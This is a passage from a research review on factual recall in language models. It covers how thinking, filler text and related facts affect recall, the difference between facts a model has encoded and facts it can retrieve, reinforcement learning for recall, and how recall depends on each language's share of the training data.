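| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

GPT-5 mini provides the clearest evidence of better recall, because with thinking on it attempted far fewer questions and still got more right. GPT-5 attempted more questions but gave fewer wrong answers, so extra guessing can't explain its gain either. The evidence from Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker. With thinking on, it attempted 71% of the questions instead of 42%, but the share of attempts that were correct hardly changed, from 30% to 32%. The two small Qwen models abstained more often with thinking on but did not recall more.

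Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found similar gains when they compared normal thinking with thinking that was forced to be empty. Normal thinking raised gpt-oss-20b's score on TriviaQA from 45% to 60%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter thinking version of Olmo 3 from 41% to 55%. On Natural Questions, the two models gained 6 and 5 points. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters gained less than a point on each test.

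gpt-oss-20b's thinking averaged only 94 tokens on these questions, so a few sentences were enough for a large gain. Asking models to "think step-by-step" added another 0.8 points on average. But thinking helped much more in mathematics, raising gpt-oss-20b's score on MATH from 26% to 81%.

Turning off thinking in a model trained to use it may exaggerate how much thinking helps, because the model has had less practice at answering directly. DeepSeek's V3, which answers directly, scored only 5 points below its reasoning counterpart, R1, on SimpleQA.

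Li's comparison covers the most models. He ran his Incompressible Knowledge Probes on 30 pairs, each made up of the same model with and without thinking, and collected one answer per question from each. Thinking raised the score in 18 pairs, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. On Li's scale, making a model about 40% larger would raise its score by the same amount.

The effect of thinking on scores ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li attributes the losses largely to models refusing more often when they think, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse recall.

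Thinking helped most in the third and fourth of Li's seven tiers of obscurity and did not help in the seventh. But it can help with fairly obscure facts if the model is large enough. In the sixth tier, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% without thinking and 46.4% with it.

Newer models also benefit from thinking on questions with several answers. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asked for lists of three to ten facts, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award. Thinking raised the factual score of every model tested with and without it, but helped less when each item required further details, such as a recipient and a result. Giving models the relevant Wikipedia page helped far more, adding between 34 and 65 points.

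### The best of many answers

A single answer may understate what a model can recall, because it might give the right answer only occasionally. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a question is correct. To estimate it, they generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one of those:

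pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. A test's score is the average over its questions.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Thinking to Recall* to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They generated up to 100 answers per question, with thinking on and off. The questions came from SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

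Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both tests. The gap between thinking and not thinking often widened as k increased, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled pass@k, as with Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. If thinking had only made already likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed with more attempts, as it did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, where reinforcement learning helped with one attempt but barely changed results with 16.

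A model can get a high pass@k without recalling the answer, though. Suppose it can only narrow a museum's opening year to between 1900 and 1940. If it spreads 100 guesses over those years, one will probably be right. Thinking could therefore raise pass@k just by making the guesses more varied. To reduce this problem, Gekhman and colleagues chose EntityQuestions templates with many possible answers, such as the names of authors and spouses. The gains on those questions are better evidence of recall than gains on questions about years.

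Breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to explain the gains, because thinking didn't help more on the SimpleQA Verified questions labelled as complex than on the others. There were few complex questions, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Filler text

Thinking might help with questions that need no step-by-step reasoning simply by giving the model more computation. A model passes each token through all its layers, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones, so even meaningless text between the question and the answer gives it more opportunity to process the question.

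Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

Perhaps Gemini answers better in thinking mode because it had more training in that mode. To check, the researchers compared inserting "Let me think." once with repeating it. Repeating it gave consistently better results, so the length itself mattered.

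On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, but results then fell steadily at about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. Filler contains no false claims that could lead the model to a wrong answer, so the decline shows that very long thinking can harm recall in other ways. Ordinary thinking isn't this repetitive, though, so it may start to harm recall at a different length.

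*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler also helped several open models on computation problems, though not every model or on every task. Kimi K2.5 solved 28.7% of a set of equation problems without filler and 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots before answering. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model uses the extra tokens to work on the question.

Filler gave most of the benefit when the model had only one attempt. With real thinking, Gemini's accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only one or two points higher than with filler. These figures leave out a few per cent of the questions. Over many attempts, filler never matched real thinking, so the content of the thinking must also matter.

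### Recalling related facts

While thinking about these questions, Gemini often listed possible answers or recalled related facts, and rarely worked through a chain of deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. Similarly, thinking of a person's colleagues can help you remember that person's name.

To test it, they had another model extract the facts from each piece of thinking and removed any that merely repeated the question or linked it to its answer. They gave the rest back to Gemini, either in the prompt with thinking off or in place of its thinking, and compared both versions with filler of about the same length.

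The facts worked clearly better than filler in both versions. With thinking off, providing the facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with the short list of facts worked as well as using the full thinking text.

The filtering left in some mentions of the answer that were not tied to the question, and these could have acted as hints. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank, but the facts still helped more than filler. This is good evidence that related facts help recall, at least in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model in these experiments.

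The paper's main example shows how hard it is to separate recall from reasoning. With thinking off, Gemini gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when it was given the list without the tenth king. The earlier names may have helped it recall the next one, but they also let it count to nine, which is a simple form of reasoning.

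### Invented facts

The model recalls these intermediate facts itself, so some are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked each one using Gemini with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this gap could arise because models make more mistakes of every kind on harder questions, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted the accuracy of attempts containing false facts against the accuracy of attempts without them and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where a slope of 1 would suggest no effect.

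This is weaker evidence than the raw percentages suggest. Some questions had as few as ten attempts in a group, so their accuracy estimates were noisy. Noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even if false facts do no harm. An attempt that starts badly could also produce both a false fact and a wrong answer without the false fact causing the wrong answer. The link is plausible and fits the Mylopoulos example, but the size of the causal effect is unknown.

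The link could still help developers choose between answers. Selecting only attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But checking those facts required web search, so this method would not count as closed-book recall.

### Reconciling the findings

GPT-5's results on SimpleQA show a large gain from some thinking and no further gain from much more. Going from no thinking to an average of 477 tokens doubled its accuracy and raised its F-score from about 28% to 53%. With ten times as many tokens, its F-score was still around 52%. Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, so they captured the initial gain. The main experiment by Zhao and colleagues started after most of that gain had occurred.

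The studies also measured different things. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 10 of 100 attempts and the same wrong answer in 60. Its pass@10 is about 67%, but a single attempt is right only 10% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts will almost always be wrong. Thinking can therefore greatly expand the set of answers a model can reach while adding much less to its usual score, and a user who can't check the answers benefits only from the increase in the usual score.

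There is strong evidence that some thinking helps larger models recall facts, since several research groups have found this on different tests and with both single and repeated answers. The size of the benefit is much less certain because it varies with the model, the prompt and how the test treats refusals. For models from 2025, there is also good evidence that longer thinking soon stops helping. Among newer models, Jackson and colleagues list Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% accuracy on AA-Omniscience at maximum effort and 66% at the next setting down. These scores are consistent with a plateau, but two neighbouring settings aren't enough to tell where it begins.

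The reason for the plateau is less clear. Thinking provably can't supply an arbitrary fact missing from the parameters, because of the information bound, but nobody has shown that this is why most models stop improving. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have encoded but can't produce from the question alone.

These results count against the claim that reasoning adds almost nothing to factual recall. They are still compatible with pretraining supplying the facts, since thinking helped least when the model was small or the facts were extremely obscure. A record score on a knowledge test may therefore partly reflect the model's use of thinking, although more thinking time is unlikely to keep raising the score.

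## Are wrong answers missing facts, or stored facts the model fails to retrieve?

If a model gets a factual question wrong because it never stored the answer, fixing the error takes a larger model or better pretraining data, but if it stored the answer and failed to recall it, post-training might be enough. For facts from Wikipedia, most errors by the strongest models of 2025 seem to be failures of recall, though this does not hold for small models or very obscure facts.

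### A test for stored facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion, separates errors caused by missing facts from failures to retrieve stored ones. It uses a benchmark, WikiProfile, with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give the model the Wikipedia text that precedes Paterson's name and ask it to continue. A second version ends with a question asking for the bassist's name. Both versions resemble the form in which the fact appeared in pretraining, so they should make it as easy as possible for the model to produce. The model answers each version eight times with thinking off. The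 fact counts as encoded if more than half of the answers to either version are correct, excluding answers the grader can't mark as right or wrong.

Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reversed questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. One question in each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other uses everyday language. A model counts as knowing the fact only if more than half of its answers to each of the four questions are right. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

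The researchers ask the recall questions with thinking on and off, which gives five possible profiles for each fact:

| Profile | Completes the passage with "Bobby Paterson" | Knows the fact without thinking | Knows the fact with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
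| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

In the last case, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts or guessed it, or the passage test may have missed a fact the model had encoded.

### Results for 13 models

The table shows six of the 13 models. The first four columns of figures are shares of all facts. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of encoded facts that the model recalled directly.

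| | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 65% |
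| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 74% |

The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts that had failed the passage test. This is good evidence that thinking mostly helps models retrieve stored facts, because inference from other knowledge should have helped with unencoded facts too.

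In the Gemma 3 family, larger models stored more facts and were also better at recalling the facts they had stored. Between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of all facts, and direct recall rose from 6% to 47% of encoded facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same models that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily get better at recall. Recall failures did rise from 13% to 32% of all facts, but largely because the larger models had more encoded facts to fail on.

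The definitions also make recall look worse than encoding. A model is credited with encoding a fact if it succeeds on either of two passage tasks, but with knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. GPT-5 recalled 65% of its encoded facts by that standard and 83% when only the two direct questions counted. The second result, a failure rate of about 17% rather than 35%, is a better guide to how often a single ordinary question would fail. Most of the difference comes from the reversed questions, because changing the wording had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons.

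### Clues in the passage

The passage might let a model infer an answer it had never stored. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which selected the facts, to avoid answers that a reader could guess. For example, their instructions rule out "South Africa" as the end of a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg. But they recommend "tennis player" as the end of a sentence that introduces Liam Broady as a British professional, and a model that had stored nothing about him might well guess that answer. Later checks removed almost two-thirds of the candidates, though some guessable answers may have survived.

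Guessing would have to be very common to overturn the main result. If a model appears to have encoded a share x of the facts, and it can infer a share g of the answers it hasn't stored, the true share is

e = (x − g) / (1 − g)

When x is 95%, e is 94% if the passages reveal a fifth of the missing answers and 90% if they reveal half. It falls to 75% only if they reveal four-fifths. The smallest Gemma model completed just 14% of the passages correctly, so a weak model can guess few of the answers, though a stronger one would be better at guessing.

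Partial storage is harder to rule out. Suppose a model has stored only 3 of the roughly 9 bits needed to specify an opening year. If the passage narrows the choice to eight years, those 3 bits could be enough to pick the right one. The fact would then count as encoded, but the model could not learn to recall the year from the question alone, because the other 6 bits came from the passage.

This doubt applies mainly to the encoded facts that a model never recalls, about 11% of all facts for Gemini 3 Pro. The model produced the other encoded facts, 87% of the total, without the passage, either directly or after thinking. Apart from lucky guesses, those answers must have come from its parameters.

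A model may also have memorised the sentence without being able to use the fact in it, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies that never varied in wording. More varied pretraining text fixed this, so recall failures don't always need to be fixed in post-training.

### Rare facts

Rare facts matter most to the dispute because researchers have usually attributed errors on them to limited storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. The recall gap of about 21 points was more than four times the encoding gap, and thinking narrowed it to 12.5 points.

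The gap in encoding was much larger for a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. This fits the usual explanation that small models run out of capacity or need more exposures to learn a rare fact.

### Reversed questions

A model can also learn a fact in one direction and be unable to use it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They used invented celebrities so that the models could not have seen the facts before, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes. For example, the models learned that Daphne Barrington directed the film "A Journey Through Time". The training text always put her name before the description, so asking who directed the film tests the reverse direction.

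Reversing the question has a much weaker effect on recall of real facts than of facts about the invented celebrities. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reversed ones. Thinking cut the gap from nine points to two. Ordinary text often states a well-known fact in both orders, which probably explains much of the difference between real and invented facts.

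In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers infer that models learn the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. That doesn't follow, because lettered options let a model answer using only the direction it learned. If Love and Money is one of four bands listed, the model can check who played bass in each. Thinking could help in the same way, by producing candidate bands for the model to check.

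Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. They taught models facts in the order "A, then B" and tested whether the models could get from B to A. After ordinary next-token training, accuracy was near zero. Hiding some words and training the models to restore them raised it to between 17% and 100%, depending on the method and the set of facts. But when they never hid A, so that the models never had to predict A from B, accuracy fell to zero on all three sets where they tried this.

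They also compared the models' internal activity for each fact and its reverse, and found that the two were far apart even in models that could answer both. These were small models trained on artificial facts, and the tests could have missed a more complicated link between the two directions. If the reverse entry doesn't exist, the model failed to store the fact rather than retrieve it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training models on each passage both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same compute.

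Whether a model can use a fact may depend on the type of question as well as its direction. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* found that, across all six types of question, in 48% of cases a fact the model could already use in one type was not available in another by the expected time.

The same study searched other models for small groups of parameters that mattered for one fact in one kind of question. In a test on countries' official languages, switching off such a group cut accuracy on the target question by 29% to 89%, but by at most 8% on other facts or on other questions about the same fact. Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the loss, apparently by using parameters tied to other kinds of question. Whether a fact is stored may therefore be a matter of degree, since a model can hold it in a form that lets the model complete a Wikipedia sentence but not answer a question.

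### Training models to recall facts

If the strongest models fail to recall many of the facts they have stored, training might improve recall without adding new ones. Three studies tested this with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to factual questions.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, designed their experiment to rule out learning new facts. They took questions from PopQA, a set about people, places and works, and counted how often each subject and answer appeared together in large collections of text. They trained the model on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, and tested it on held-out questions whose subject and answer often did. The model had missed every question in both sets three times in a row before training. The two sets asked about different kinds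 of relation, so the model couldn't improve on the test by practising the same kind of question, such as who wrote a book.

After reinforcement learning, accuracy on the held-out facts rose from 0% to 10.1% for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and from 0% to 7.1% for one with 30 billion. Fine-tuning on the correct answers to the same training questions left both models below 1%. The starting score is zero because of how the researchers chose the questions, and a model would get a few right on another try by luck. The low scores after fine-tuning suggest that luck explains little of the gain. But the text counts only approximate what Qwen's models saw in pretraining, and the models still missed about nine in ten of the held-out facts after reinforcement learning.

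The difference seems to have come from training the model on its own fresh attempts. The smaller model, fine-tuned on its own correct answers, reached 9.6% when the researchers kept generating new answers as it improved, and 2.4% when they generated them only once.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve recall with instructions alone. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-R1 beat V3 by 23.7 points when both answered directly. Telling the models to work down the classification, from chapter to range to individual code, cut the gap to 7.5 points, mostly by raising V3's score from 54% to 72%. V3 evidently held much of the relevant knowledge. But the models could also use a code's place in the hierarchy to rule out some options, so part of the gain may come from inference rather than recall.

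Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b to think before answering TriviaQA questions, then tested it on other sets:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The scores come from a grader that first extracts a single answer from the response. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose far more, by 27 points, but much of that gain came from giving answers in the expected form. The SimpleQA gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The model's thinking became only 13 tokens longer on average and didn't look better reasoned, but the trained model often reached the right answer sooner.

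Reinforcement learning can also improve recall without thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer immediately, and removed test questions about facts in the training set. Scores on Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 points. Fine-tuning on the same questions changed scores by less than 3 points, so familiarity with the type of question can't explain much of the gain.

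To see where the new correct answers came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among questions that a model first got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, but only 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. With 256 attempts at each question, the original models did almost as well as the trained ones. Training had mostly turned answers the models already gave occasionally into their first choice.

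None of the three models improved meaningfully on SimpleQA. The researchers say a model that almost never answers correctly gets too few rewards to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ma and Hewitt trained on the much easier TriviaQA, where rewards were plentiful, and still saw almost no gain on SimpleQA. More likely, models of this size have stored few of the facts SimpleQA tests. DeepSeek's much larger V3-Base, which probably had more stored facts to retrieve, gained ten points on SimpleQA from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

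### Does recall training reduce the need for scale?

Calderon and colleagues suggest that future gains "may rely less on scaling" and more on making better use of what models have encoded. The strongest support comes from Yang and colleagues' results on Natural Questions. After training, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 34.1%, close to the 34.6% that the 72-billion-parameter version scored without that training. Better recall therefore raised the smaller model's score about as much as a tenfold increase in size would have. But the same training raised the larger model's score to 49.6%, so it didn't reduce the advantage of size.

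Li's probes suggest instead that the facts are missing, because scores on obscure facts rise by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The choice of facts probably explains most of the disagreement. Even the rare facts in WikiProfile come from Wikipedia, and its creators describe their facts as "relatively prominent". A quarter of Li's questions ask about computer scientists, whom he sampled by number of citations. On average, models recognised 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. In his hardest tier, the best models still scored only about 22% to 28%, partly by guessing.

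WikiProfile scores also rise with model size among models that have not yet encoded most of its facts. The share of facts known with or without thinking rose from 2% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 46% in the largest. That is about 31 points per tenfold increase in parameters, nearly twice the slope of Li's line. Encoding limits the score until a model has stored nearly all the tested facts, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have on WikiProfile.

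A low score on Li's questions doesn't prove that the facts are missing, because he had no equivalent of the passage test. Thinking greatly improved DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on his second-hardest tier, so the model must have stored many of those facts but been unable to recall them directly. Thinking produced no similar gain on the hardest tier, as one would expect if the facts were missing, but they could also be stored too weakly for the model to recall even with thinking.

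## How far does recall in a language depend on its share of the training data?

A model may recall a fact when asked in German but not when asked in Hindi. Models usually do better in languages with more training text, but how much this matters depends on the kind of fact. By late 2026, the best model in Anthropic's published results did almost as well on MMLU questions in Yoruba, a West African language with little text online, as in English. Facts known mainly to speakers of one language are a harder test, and models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed to recall them in other languages.

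### Languages on the web

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. For its language statistics, it runs a language-detection program on each HTML page and counts only the page's main language.

Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis of a 2026 crawl, lists 122 language codes that each account for less than 0.1% of pages. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, accounts for one page in 8,000, and Amharic, with about 35 million, accounts for one in 22,000.

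Estimates of the largest languages' shares of the web depend on what researchers count. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* counts pages instead and, partly by estimation, puts English at 20.1%, Chinese at 19.0% and Hindi at 3.8%. Many sites have pages in several languages, so the two methods can give very different results.

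Training text can be more skewed toward English than the web is. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) note in *ATLAS* that only 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were non-English. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, so all other languages combined made up roughly 1.2 trillion.

### Natural and boosted sampling

A developer can sample each language in proportion to its available text, or boost small languages by sampling their text more often. A common formula covers both choices:

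pᵢ = qᵢ^α / (q₁^α + q₂^α + … + qₙ^α)

Here qᵢ is a language's share of the available text and pᵢ is its share of the training mix. Setting α to 1 keeps the natural shares, and setting it to 0 makes all shares equal. If one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%, an α of 0.5 raises the second to about 9% of the mix.

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, compared such mixes in experiments with more than 100 models and 23 languages. The table shows how the loss of an 85-million-parameter model differed between natural and equal shares:

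| Language group | Natural share | Equal share | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic, including English | 28.1% | 20% | +1.8% |
| Romance | 26.5% | 20% | +2.0% |
| Slavic | 24.5% | 20% | +1.9% |
| Chinese | 13.0% | 20% | −4.5% |
| Indic, including Hindi | 7.9% | 20% | −10.4% |

The Indic group improved about five times as much as any large group got worse, so boosting it was cheap. He and colleagues describe the relationship with a power law:

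Lᵢ = Lᵢ* × pᵢ^(−γᵢ)

Lᵢ* is the loss when the group makes up all the training text, and γᵢ measures how much the group benefits from a larger share. γ is 0.131 for Indic and 0.068 for Germanic, so doubling the share lowers Indic loss by 8.7% and Germanic loss by 4.6%. The γ values stayed the same as models grew from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, so the larger of these models depended on share as much as the smaller ones.

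Loss is only a rough guide to factual recall, because most of it comes from predicting ordinary sentences. Loss also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Models trained on a single language group had a loss of 0.64 for Indic and 2.83 for Germanic, but this doesn't mean they were better at Hindi than at English. He et al. attribute such differences to the tokeniser's uneven vocabulary. The tokeniser probably split Indic words into many small pieces, most of them easy to predict.

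A language's share of training tokens can overstate how much text in that language a model is trained on. If a Hindi sentence takes three times as many tokens as its English translation, 9 billion Hindi tokens contain as much information as 3 billion English ones.

### Text in other languages

The law proposed by He and colleagues assumes that a language group's loss depends only on its own share of the training data. In one test, they fixed the Romance share and varied the Germanic and Slavic shares, and Romance loss hardly changed. But when they split the Indic languages into two groups, more text in one group lowered the loss on the other.

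*ShapleyLaw* (2026) disputes the assumption that training on one language helps with other languages only if they belong to the same family. It describes two models of the same size, trained on the same total amount of text, that had clearly different losses on Chinese depending on how their training data combined Chinese with Japanese and Spanish.

Longpre and colleagues measured help from other languages directly, in 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They replaced the amount of text in the usual loss formula with an "effective" amount:

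D_eff = S(D_own) + τ₁S(D₁) + τ₂S(D₂) + τ₃S(D₃) + τ_other S(D_other)

Each τ is the value of another language's text relative to the language's own. The function S reduces the value of repeated text. If a language has U distinct tokens and the model trains on D tokens in total, with D larger than U, then

S(D) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

S(D) can't exceed U(1 + 1/λ), however often the text repeats. If λ is 0.5, for example, a billion distinct tokens would never be worth more than 3 billion. Longpre and colleagues saw these diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili. Repetition may help recall more than this suggests, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about twice as much after 1,000 exposures to each biography as after 100.

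Text in other languages also mattered. On held-out language mixes, a formula using only a language's own text accounted for 64% of the variation in loss. The full formula, with separate weights for the three languages that most often appeared alongside it, accounted for 82%.

The effect of a second language depended on the pair. Longpre and colleagues scored pairs on a scale where zero means the second language neither helps nor hurts. Languages usually interfered with each other, but less when they shared a script. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. English was among the five most helpful second languages for 19 of 30 languages. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals.

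Adding languages takes up model capacity. By one estimate, a developer who quadruples the number of languages needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total to keep the loss from rising. Each language would then need 32% less text than before, because text in one language also helps the model learn others.

### Scores by language

Most published comparisons use translations of MMLU. The table gives each Claude model's score as a percentage of its own English score:

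| Model | Test | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Translated MMLU | 80.1% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Translated MMLU | 92.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Translated MMLU | 94.2% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Translated MMLU | 96.7% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
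| Claude Fable 5.2 | Global-MMLU | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

The scores come from three versions of Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support*. An October 2025 copy covers the two oldest models, a June 2026 copy covers Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and the November 2026 version covers the rest. The latest version switched to Global-MMLU, which extends MMLU to 42 languages, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

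During 2025, the gap for larger models narrowed only slightly. The Yoruba score rose three points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, a trade magazine article, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5's thinking version was only marginally better than o3 in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba.

The gap narrowed more for small models, especially in Hindi and Swahili, although Haiku 4.5 used thinking and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored almost as well in Yoruba as in English, but Haiku 5.5 still scored 13% lower. The change of test could explain part of the improvement since 2025, but the small model's rise from 53% to 87% of its English score is probably too large to come from that alone.

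Relative scores also make a weak model look better than it is, because guessing earns points in every language. If Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 80% in English, its Yoruba score would be 37%, nearly half as high. After the usual correction for four-option guessing, it would have known 73% of the answers in English and 16% in Yoruba, or about a fifth as many.

Independent tests also suggest that the gap is now small for the best models. Artificial Analysis uses *Global-MMLU-Lite*, a reduced version of Global-MMLU with about 400 questions in each of 16 languages. It reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 93.2%, with 95% in English and 94% in Hindi. If the model scored no higher than 95% in any language, its average across Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese must have been at least 85%.

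Older results show that size alone doesn't close the gap. OpenAI tested its models on a translated version of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. GPT-4 scored 89.7% in English but 31.7% in Yoruba. GPT-4o mini, a later and smaller model, scored 43.8% in Yoruba, and GPT-4o scored 65.8%. Better data, a better tokeniser or other changes in training must have contributed to the higher Yoruba scores.

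### Facts stored in one language

A model may answer a question in Hindi incorrectly because the fact never appeared in its training text, because it learned the fact from text in another language and cannot recall it in Hindi, or because the question is badly translated.

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested the second cause in *ECLeKTic*. They picked articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, used Gemini to write questions about them, and had people check the questions. One question was who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German edition. The researchers translated all 384 questions into the other 11 languages and tested models without search.

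They reported how often a model answered correctly in both the source language and the target language, and how often it succeeded in the target language when it had already succeeded in the source language. Dividing the first figure by the second gives its accuracy in the source language:

| Model | Correct in source language | Transferred to target language | Correct in both |
|---|---|---|---|
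| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 23.5% | 2.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Gemini 2.0 Pro failed in 58% of cases. In 36% of cases it couldn't answer correctly even in the source language, and in 22% it answered correctly in the source language but not in another. Nearly all of the small models' failures were of the first kind, though these models may still have stored some of the facts.

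The method assumes that a model saw little about a topic in a language if that language's Wikipedia has no article on it. Some facts will have appeared elsewhere in that language, which would make transfer look better than it was. To check whether obscure topics made transfer look worse, Goldman and colleagues wrote 964 questions about heavily viewed articles. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer rate on these was 67.8%, almost the same as on the original questions.

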